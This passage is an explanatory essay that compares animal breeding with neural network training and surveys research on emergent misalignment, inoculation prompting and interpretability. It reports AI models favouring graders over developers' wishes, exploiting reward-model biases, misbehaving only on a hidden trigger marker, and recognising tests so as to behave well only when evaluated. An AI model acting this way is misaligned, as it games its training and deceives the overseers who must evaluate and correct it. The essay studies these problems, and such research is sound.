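If the farmer selects only on weight, β is 0.25 for weight and 0 for walking. Each generation, weight rises by 4 × 0.25 = 1 kilogram and the walking score changes by −1 × 0.25 = −0.25 points. The farmer can prevent this decline by selecting just as hard on walking. The walking score then stays constant, but the weight gain drops to 4 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.75 kilograms. A farmer who never scored the sheep's walking could not do either calculation, and would discover the problem when the sheep began to limp.

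Something like this happened to broilers, the chickens raised for meat. *Proximal femoral head transcriptome reveals novel candidate genes related to epiphysiolysis* cites a comparison of chicken lines typical of 1957 and of 2005, raised in identical conditions so that any difference would be genetic. The growth rate had risen by more than 400 percent, and the birds needed half as much feed per kilogram gained. Over the same decades, skeletal defects, metabolic disorders and changes in immune function became more common.

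Many of the birds also walk badly. *Prioritization of Farm Animal Welfare Issues Using Expert Consensus* mentions a survey in which nearly a third had a poor gait and 3.3 percent could not walk at all. Lame birds chose feed that contained a painkiller and then walked better, so they were probably in pain. According to *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, farmers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it by giving the birds less feed or longer hours of darkness.

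Side effects can also reduce the trait the breeder wanted. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* reports that lame boars gain less weight per day and that sows that move well tend to have larger litters. Breeders could also select on legs and feet, since estimates of the heritability of claw traits in Angus cattle ranged from 0.16 to 0.37.

### Belyaev's foxes

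In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness alone. He and his successors tested hundreds of foxes and bred from the friendliest. Over about 60 years, according to the review *Being a Dog*, the foxes' cortisol, a stress hormone, fell drastically compared with that of control animals, and their bodies changed in ways that resembled the change from wolf to dog. In the popular version of the story, selection for tameness produced floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats.

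One proposed mechanism involves neural crest cells, which move through the early embryo and help form the face, the skin's pigment cells and part of the adrenal glands. If tame foxes have slightly fewer or weaker neural crest cells, selecting for tameness would also change their snouts and coats.

In 2020 Lord and colleagues objected that the foxes in the story were not wild to begin with. They argued that much of the change in the foxes' bodies had happened before 1959. Belyaev's animals came from Canadian fur farms, where, according to *Being a Dog*, farmers had already selected for docility for more than 50 generations. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports Lord and colleagues with measurements of skulls from wild foxes, farmed foxes not selected for tameness, and Belyaev's line. The two farmed groups differed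 from each other, but each differed more from the wild foxes. The study had few skulls and describes itself as preliminary.

The neural crest explanation is also in doubt. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* accepts that breeding experiments reveal real correlated responses, but points out that one gene need not affect both traits, since different genes may tend to be inherited together. *The taming of the neural crest* found that most domesticated mammals have only some of the supposedly typical features, while dogs have all of them and foxes come fairly close. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* rejects both tameness and the neural crest as the common cause.

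That paper also lists what researchers have meant by "tame". Some mean less fear or aggression, others a weaker reaction to stress in general, and others more interest in company. One author thought that domestic animals had become less aware of their surroundings, partly because of poorer hearing and eyesight. So one fox might sit calmly beside its keeper because it likes people and another because it notices less, and a breeder who scored only calmness would treat them alike. Developers face the same difficulty with networks that have the same accuracy but different mechanisms.

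Even so, Belyaev succeeded in breeding tame foxes without knowing which genes were responsible. By comparing the foxes with the wrong starting population, people misjudged how much else the breeding had changed.

### The case for the comparison

The argument from birth control judges evolution by whether people want to spread their genes. But the natural way to judge dog breeding is by whether dogs became good at the herding, guarding or companionship people chose them for, and on the whole they did. Most breeds seldom attack people unprompted, and those that do are mostly ones that breeders made aggressive on purpose.

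Selective breeding resembles training because in each case someone chooses both the environment and the selection criterion. Developers decide which text goes into pre-training, write the tasks for reinforcement learning and choose how to score the answers. In natural selection, nobody makes these choices. Learning within a lifetime also differs from training, because people cannot choose what their brains find rewarding. A parent can punish a child who enjoys bullying, for example, but cannot switch off the pleasure. Breeding therefore seems the better comparison for understanding what deliberate selection can achieve.

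Developers don't fully control the criterion, because they choose the test but not which traits pass it. In the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues examined, the model increasingly favoured satisfying the grader over following its developers' wishes. Belyaev's calmness test had the same weakness, since a fox might pass it because of dull hearing.

Selective breeding also differs from gradient descent in ways that mostly favour gradient descent, which doesn't have to wait for useful variation to appear. A dog's genome has no room for the concept of an ideal companion, whereas a language model can learn it from text, though it may not act on it. A more disturbing difference appears if we imagine dogs becoming far cleverer than people. They might decide they could create better owners, who would play with them all day, and have no further use for us.

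Ruby, in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (2026), instead uses the comparison to correct the idea that AI is a machine like a car or a dishwasher. Ruby counts as technology anything that people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, so a dog is technology and a wolf is not. Wheat and horses also count, although no engineer designed their parts, and Ruby puts AI in the same group. Neither this comparison nor the slogan "grown, not built" is evidence that AI will be as docile as a horse.

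Other writers do find the comparison with dogs reassuring. Mint's *What AI has in common with dogs* describes the hope that AI will help and obey people as dogs do. It then casts doubt on that hope, since AI could soon be improving itself far faster than any breeder could improve a dog. Dogs also became part of human life over thousands of years, while people remained much cleverer than dogs.

### Correlated responses in a network

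Something like Lande's equation describes what a training step does to outputs that nobody was training. Take a list of outputs, such as the scores that a model gives to particular answers to particular prompts. Each output has its own gradient. Let K_ij be the dot product of the gradients of outputs i and j, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A step that pushes on output j with strength b_j moves the weights by b_j times that output's gradient, so output i changes by about K_ij × b_j. Adding up the effects of all the pushes gives

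Δf = Kb

where Δf lists the changes in the outputs. The strength b_j is the learning rate times the rate at which the loss falls as output j rises. It is zero for any output that the loss ignores. Theorists call K the neural tangent kernel.

| | Breeding: Δz = Gβ | One gradient step: Δf = Kb |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The average traits of a population | The outputs of one network |
| What pushes | How strongly breeding success depends on each trait | How strongly the loss depends on each output |
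| Why other things change too | Some genes affect both traits, or pass to offspring together | Some weights affect both outputs |
| What progress requires | Heritable differences between animals | A gradient that is not zero |

The three-weight model from the section on training histories has an owl output, w1 × w2, and a number output, w1 × w3. If all the weights are 1, the gradient of the number output is (1, 0, 1) and that of the owl output is (1, 1, 0). Their dot product is 1, and the dot product of the number gradient with itself is 2, so a push of 0.1 on the number output raises it by about 0.2 and raises the owl output by 0.1. If the weights start at −1, 1 and −1 instead, the dot product of the two gradients is −1, and the same push lowers the owl output by 0.1. In a breeder's terms, the two outputs have a positive genetic covariance in the first network and a negative one in the second.

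The resemblance is slightly more than notational. If we made many copies of a network and added a small independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight of every copy, the covariance between outputs i and j across the copies would be about σ² × K_ij. For these copies, K is the G table apart from a constant factor.

Gradient descent and breeding are similar only in form. Gradient descent changes one network, so it can continue when a breeder would have run out of heritable differences. Animals' genes also vary by different amounts and tend to be inherited in groups, so G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances, depends on a population's history as well as on what the genes do. In a single gradient step, two outputs can affect each other only through weights that they share.

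Both formulas predict only short-term change, because G changes slowly as selection uses up variation, and K can change quickly as the weights, and therefore the gradients, change. AdamW also changes K by using a separate step size for each weight. K has a row for every possible output on every possible prompt, which is too many to write down, so developers, like the farmer with the sheep, have to decide which traits to include.

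### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, they became more likely to express hostility to humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. (The teacher that passed on harmful traits through lists of numbers was a model of this kind.) *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse such requests while giving malicious answers to open-ended questions.

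Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three models trained this way. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its training subject, eight times per prompt.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% |
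| Risky financial advice | 34.5% |
| Dangerous sports | 27.3% |

Most answers were still acceptable, but one in four is a very high rate for something that none of the training examples mentioned.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. These models learned to write the same sort of flawed code, but the educational setting greatly reduced the wider misalignment. The breeding comparison does not explain this if the selected trait is "writes insecure code", since a heavy sheep passes on the same genes whatever the farmer wants it for. The kernel formula explains it better, because the teaching request changes the prompt and therefore the gradient of the flawed code. That gradient can then overlap less with the gradients of malicious answers.

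### Why the change is broad

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on every subject. Suppose its tendency to give bad advice on medicine is 3a + c, where the weight a affects every subject and c affects only medicine. Each other subject has its own version of c. Training on bad medical advice raises both weights, and the gradient for a is three times as large because a has three times the effect. A step that raises c by 1 therefore raises a by 3, so the tendency rises by 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 for medicine and by 3 × 3 = 9 for every other subject.

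Raising c alone by 10 would have been a narrow solution that fitted the medical examples equally well. But gradient descent moved the weights a distance of only about 3.2 to reach its broad solution. In a model like this, the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one because pre-training has already produced a weight with a strong effect on every subject. In a real language model, which is trained on a great deal of fiction about villains, a general concept of malicious or careless advice might have a similarly broad effect.

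Some evidence fits this picture. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, about the simplest change one can make to a table of weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to steer one fine-tuning run towards a narrow solution. They found no strong run that behaved better on broad questions while fitting the training data at least as well. They also found that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test questions.

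*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions another approach, in which Soligo and colleagues added a loss that penalises departures from the original model's predictions, to find changes that avoid broad misalignment. This is like the farmer who selects on walking as well as weight.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training generalises so broadly. It adds that misalignment rates can shift substantially when researchers score identical answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not separate malice from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same type. The debate over the foxes was similarly about what "tame" means and which animals to compare.

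*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a misleading result of this kind. The researchers used narrow training to make models misaligned, then found that a few good examples seemed to cure them almost at once. Much of the apparent cure came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The effect still appeared, but the researchers concluded that it is much more brittle than earlier work implied. A selectively bred line of animals does not swing back and forth like this, partly because each generation takes so long and changes so little.

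### Inoculation prompting

Developers can reduce the side effect by changing the prompts in the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first showed this with two harmless traits. They fine-tuned a model on school mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then trained another model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example, and removed the instruction for the test. This model answered in English but still often used capitals.

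They applied the same idea to insecure code. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded the training examples, the models still learned to write insecure code but developed far less broad misalignment. The approach also reduced misalignment in models trained to cheat on tasks and in models trained on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers were not harmful, yet training on them had produced some misalignment.

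An instruction that described the flawed code worked, but a very similar one that left out the flaws did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. The loss could produce this effect. When a model chooses between two answers and training favours one of them, the push towards that answer is proportional to one minus its current probability. If the probability is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

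Inoculation prompting resembles the way breeders correct for the environment. Good pasture raises a cow's milk yield without making her a better parent, so breeders adjust her record for it before choosing which cows to breed. In inoculation prompting, the bad behaviour is due to the instruction, as the extra milk is due to the pasture, and less of the behaviour passes into the weights. The parallel is loose, because the breeder corrects a record, while the instruction changes what the model does during training.

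One of Tan and colleagues' experiments supports their explanation. They taught a model that an invented character called Alice writes in capitals and another called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. For reasons that remain unexplained, telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" at test time could still bring out the broad misalignment, although that instruction does not ask for it and the training data never contained it.

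### Predicting without a mechanism

Breeders make useful forecasts with scales, family trees and records of how earlier generations responded. Developers could do much the same by fine-tuning copies of a model on small data sets, measuring how a long list of behaviours changes, and using the results to predict the effects of a larger run. They have some advantages over breeders, since they can copy a model exactly, test it on thousands of questions in a day and discard it if it turns out badly.

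Researchers may even be able to forecast a side effect before any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Zhang and colleagues don't say that anyone could have used this method to predict emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues discovered it. Few people would have thought to check whether a set of coding examples might affect a model's opinions about humanity.

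A commenter on the post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* made a strong case for this kind of prediction. The commenter argued that engineers cannot adjust rocket exhaust after ignition, but can design the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want, and that developers can control a model through its training in the same way. The commenter predicted, for instance, that every language model that plays chess well will have had a lot of chess in its training data, and thought that safety researchers should focus more on how models generalise from data than on finished models. Another commenter replied that to understand a car, you should drive it and also open the bonnet.

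Another commenter in the discussion compared trained models to plant varieties and most drugs, which people can use successfully without being able to explain why they behave as they do. A reply pointed out that the dangers of drugs and plants have obvious limits. A drug harms only people who take it, and a new kind of wheat resists our control only in the ways that plants usually do. Our long and mostly good record with wheat is therefore weak evidence that a very capable AI would be safe.

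Breeding is also a poor guide to behaviour that depends on a rare cue. An average describes a sheep's weight well, but a model's behaviour can change with the wording of a question. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a marker in the user's prompt, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and acceptable ones otherwise. Someone who measured this model's traits as a breeder does, without knowing about the marker, would record no side effect.

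## Explaining a failure from inside the model

When a model misbehaves only after a rare cue, some part of it must respond to the cue, and researchers can look for that part. Suppose a model gives bad advice whenever a prompt contains a certain marker. Finding the mechanism would take roughly four steps:

1. Find internal parts whose activity rises and falls with the behaviour, such as a unit that is active only on prompts with the marker.
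2. Predict what will happen if those parts change, and then change them, for example by holding the unit at zero.
3. Check that the bad advice stops and that the model's other answers stay the same.
4. Repeat the test on new prompts.

Researchers who stop after the first step can mistake an indicator for a cause. A car's fuel gauge tracks the fuel closely, but holding the needle at "full" won't keep the engine running. Researchers who skip the last step may have an explanation that covers only a dozen prompts.

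### Sparse autoencoders

The first step is hard because most single units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept is then a pattern across many units, which it shares with other concepts.

Two activations can represent three concepts. Suppose a mention of a cat sets them to 2 and 0, a law court sets them to −1 and 1.73, and a violin sets them to −1 and −1.73. The first activation is the same for a court and a violin, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. Three detectors can tell all three concepts apart. Each detector multiplies the two activations by its own pair of weights, adds the products and outputs zero if the total is negative. The weights are (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for courts and (−0.5, −0.87) for violins.

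| The text mentions | Activations | Cat detector | Court detector | Violin detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A court | −1, 1.73 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A violin | −1, −1.73 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A cat and a court | 1, 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the patterns overlap, so the detectors respond to the right concepts, but at half strength. The arrangement works well only when few concepts are present at once.

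In a real model nobody knows the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns a set of detectors from examples. It computes the detectors' outputs from the activations at one place in the model, then approximately rebuilds the activations from those outputs. Training lowers the rebuilding error while keeping nearly all the detectors at zero for any given token. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used 64 times as many detectors as activations and let only 32 be active at a time.

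The detectors are the "features" of most recent interpretability research. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. The training objective has no term for meaning, so researchers have to check separately whether a feature matches a concept the model uses.

### Circuit tracing

Features show which concepts are present at one point in a model, but not how the model gets from one to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at Anthropic for showing this. A transformer alternates attention steps with blocks of ordinary units. They trained features to imitate the blocks. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the blocks with these features gives a "replacement model".

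For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement had 10 million features. It chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of passages. (This was a hard test, because it left out tokens that the original model was more than 80 percent sure of.)

The replacement model matches the original's output half the time, so it can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the features missed, as fixed error terms, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the "Texas" feature's input.

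A diagram of all these contributions, called an attribution graph, can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and error terms, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. People then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, which might reach the same answer in another way. Nobody can interpret the error terms. The method also copies the attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. Researchers therefore test the graph by intervening on the original model.

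Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because merely damaging the model would be unlikely to make it name California's capital.

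Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The account that goes through Texas is therefore true but incomplete, as such accounts usually are. They say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model is doing, and that their published examples are a biased sample.

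### Tracing a failure

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same method to a misbehaving model. Anthropic had deliberately trained it to exploit the known biases of reward models, the automated scorers used in reinforcement learning. Its training covered some of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not others.

One bias the model had not been trained to exploit was towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When asked for a one-line poem, it still added such a verse about 85 percent of the time. Features related to reward-model biases were active in every conversation with a user. Suppressing them cut the probability of the extra verse, measured at the point where it would have begun, from about 48 percent to 12 percent.

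When asked about law schools, the model listed some and then, in 42 percent of samples, advised the user to call the emergency services about any crime they witnessed. In another 56 percent, it urged the user to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6 percent and zero.

The chocolate habit had a different cause. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the influence came from features for herbs and other cooking topics, which led directly to chocolate in this model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training had built in the habit for anything to do with recipes. But when they suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". Someone who had run only that experiment could have concluded that the bias features were the main cause. If suppressing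 a feature changes an answer, the feature matters to that answer, but it may be only a small part of the cause.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety checks. It has a good chance of missing the computation that mattered, so finding nothing wrong would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

### What has improved since

Some of the most useful results since March 2025 have come from simpler tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

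Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to strengthen or weaken a tendency. When they subtracted the list that represented recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. This explained why the score had been zero, which the testers most needed to know. It did not explain how the model recognises a test, and the steering removed only part of the effect.

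Researchers have also built tools that describe an activation in ordinary sentences. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given description. The component that writes the sentences may also describe reasoning that never took place in the model.

### More than one circuit for the same answer

An explanation can pass every test and still have rivals that pass too. Imagine a network that should answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. It has four internal units:

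- A is x − y, or zero if that is negative.
- B is y − x, or zero if that is negative.
- C is x + y.
- D is x + y − 1, or zero if that is negative.

The network adds up A + B + C − 2D and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

| x, y | A | B | C | D | A + B | C − 2D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
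| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units A and B alone give the same correct answers as the full network, and so do units C and D alone. One researcher could therefore report A and B as the circuit and describe the method as "x without y, or y without x", while another could report C and D and describe it as "at least one, but not both".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such rivals in trained networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network, with two layers of three units each, learned the same task as the example. They ran each part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that answered perfectly. For each circuit, they then counted the ways of reading its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found 535.8 on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

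Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation. Researchers wrote down two algorithms for the task and looked for units in the model that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, meaning that changing a step always had the same effect on the answer as changing the matching units. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm method. No network had exactly one explanation by the circuit method. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

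These networks are a hard case for interpretability because a task with only four possible inputs gives researchers very little evidence for choosing between explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Some competing explanations can also be true together. Both circuits operate in the four-unit network, and Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways on almost every prompt they studied. Reporting any one of these as the whole mechanism would be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also have to justify leaving out the rest of the network, which neither two-unit circuit would do.

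Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Two explanations that predict the same effects of every intervention are equally good for suppressing a fault. But if only one of them includes a step that represents the truth, the choice between them matters for deciding whether a model gave a false answer by mistake or to deceive someone.

### Good labels for random networks

Nobody can check millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to explain them and grade the explanations. Heap and colleagues used a test in which a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation of it. The model is then shown passages with some words highlighted, and uses the explanation to judge whether those words activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

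Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies cannot predict text, so their features cannot reflect anything learned in training. But in a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, the interpretability scores for the random copies were often close to those for the trained models, and in the largest model they overlapped. The scores fell to about the level of guessing only in a control where each word had a new random representation every time it appeared.

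A random network can score well because it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. A detector can therefore learn to respond to "Tuesday" and will get an accurate label. The score measures how well the label fits the feature, but not whether training produced the feature or whether the model uses it, so researchers need an intervention to find that out.

Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few. The usual scores did not reflect this difference, though in the smallest models the random copies did score noticeably worse. The paper does not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. The practical advice is to run every such test on a random network as well, which takes little extra work.

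### Models that are unusually easy to read

Researchers often test their methods on models in which they have deliberately put a fault, because they then know what the method should find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines 33 such models. Developers had trained 20 of them on documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice that made them broadly misaligned, six to play a word-guessing game, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

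Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the special training. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens and converted it into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they added more of the difference to the activations, the model wrote text much like its training data.

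They then gave these results to an AI agent, which could also question the models five times. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the models' internals. For the cat model, the first agent found the answer from the internal evidence alone. This is encouraging, since nobody could have found it by reading the lists of numbers.

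The traces seem to come from the narrowness of the training. If every example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by favouring that subject even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the difference from the activations. The models got worse at predicting their narrow training data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

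Adding ordinary text to the special data, even a tenth as much, weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But mixing also made the false facts harder to teach, especially to one of the models.

Narrowly trained models are an easy test for a method, because the faults that matter most to developers emerge from broad training on mixed data, which probably leaves fainter traces in the model. Most of the research on emergent misalignment used narrow training. The model that catered to reward-model biases was also created deliberately, which may have made its behaviour easier to trace.

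### Wolfram's case against short explanations

Better tools might overcome all these difficulties. But Byrnes, in guessing that explaining one output could take decades, assumed that a satisfying explanation exists, and some people doubt that. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* that training typically finds computations that have no explanation simple enough for a person to understand.

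Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, bases this on systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a grid of black and white cells, in which one of two rules sets each cell's colour from the cells just above it. The choices of rule at each position are the grid's "weights". Wolfram trained the grid by mutate-and-keep search, changing one choice at a time, to produce a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 rows.

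The search succeeded easily. Different runs gave different grids, and most of them had no visible plan. A person can solve the problem by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the search usually does not find that solution. Wolfram saw the same thing when he trained grids to compute logical functions. The versions he designed by hand were easy to follow but considerably larger than those the search found.

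He concludes that training samples from an enormous range of complicated computations until one happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism step by step. He calls many of these computations irreducible, meaning that running them is the quickest way to find out what they do. Someone could follow every step of one and still have no shorter account of why it works. He thinks that limiting training to understandable solutions would remove most of its power.

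The strength of this argument is that nothing in the usual loss rewards being understandable, so we have no reason to expect it by default. But Wolfram judged his grids mainly by looking at pictures of them, which can miss structure. The weights of the modular addition networks also look like noise until someone plots the right quantities and sees the circles.

One of his own experiments also suggests that the training method matters. He got a very orderly solution to a problem of this kind when he started from a uniform grid and always made the single most helpful change, which is closer to gradient descent. The same method got stuck on a harder task. Language models' everyday tasks have more structure to exploit than the task "die out after 50 rows".

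Wolfram allows for exceptions, which he calls pockets of reducibility. The motion of molecules in a gas is extremely complicated, for example, but the gas as a whole behaves simply. He expects large networks to have such regularities, but considers it an open question whether they will concern anything we want to know.

### The no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, starts from the opposite intuition. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits of logic gates.

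The circuits are reversible, so every output comes from exactly one input. A 30-bit circuit has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance of there being none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have no input ending in ten zeros whose output also ends in ten zeros, and for some of them the reason is obvious. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns ten final zeros into ten ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason for this surprising property. More exactly, it is that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a hint, accepts every circuit with the property when given the right hint of manageable length, and rejects 99 percent of random circuits whatever the hint.

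A trained network is also surprising, because its loss is far lower than a random network's. To state a similar conjecture about networks, researchers need random networks whose outputs look random. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proved that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative inputs with zero, fails this condition but meets it once a suitable constant is subtracted from its output.

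ARC and Wolfram could both be right. The hint in the conjecture may grow with the size of the circuit, and ARC does not require that people can understand it. ARC would accept a hint of several billion numbers that only a computer could use as an explanation, which is consistent with Wolfram's claim that no account short enough for people to understand exists. ARC wants computers to use such explanations for tasks like estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic.

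Studying a finished network's weights might also fail to explain its behaviour. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs, and a network's weights could in principle be like that. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) therefore proposes recording each piece of structure as it forms during training.

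The post uses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, as an example. The games' rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed give a short, complete description of the trained network, but running that description means repeating the whole of training. The post suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before and quicker to run. According to the post, ARC does not yet have a non-trivial example that it fully understands, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

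ARC has made more progress on a narrower goal. Its matching sampling principle holds that calculating from a system's internal workings can estimate its average output at least as well as running it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* describes how this goal came to guide ARC's work in 2025. ARC now has a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights.

It had also conjectured that a calculation could always do better than sampling by a certain margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on December 4, 2026, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that this is true in several cases but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which does not refute the original principle that a calculation can at least match sampling.

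### Structure already found

More hopeful researchers can point to findings in real models. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit".

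This is a short, testable account of a fairly sophisticated behaviour, and nobody designed the mechanism. It is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Wolfram's argument, that training would hardly ever produce anything people could follow. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. People also notice the structures they know how to recognise, so we cannot tell from a list of successes what share of a model's behaviour has a short explanation.

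### More modest aims

By 2026 some of the field's leading researchers had stopped aiming for a complete account. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking, but Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of that hope "probably dead". In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where a simple method had worked better than complex ones.

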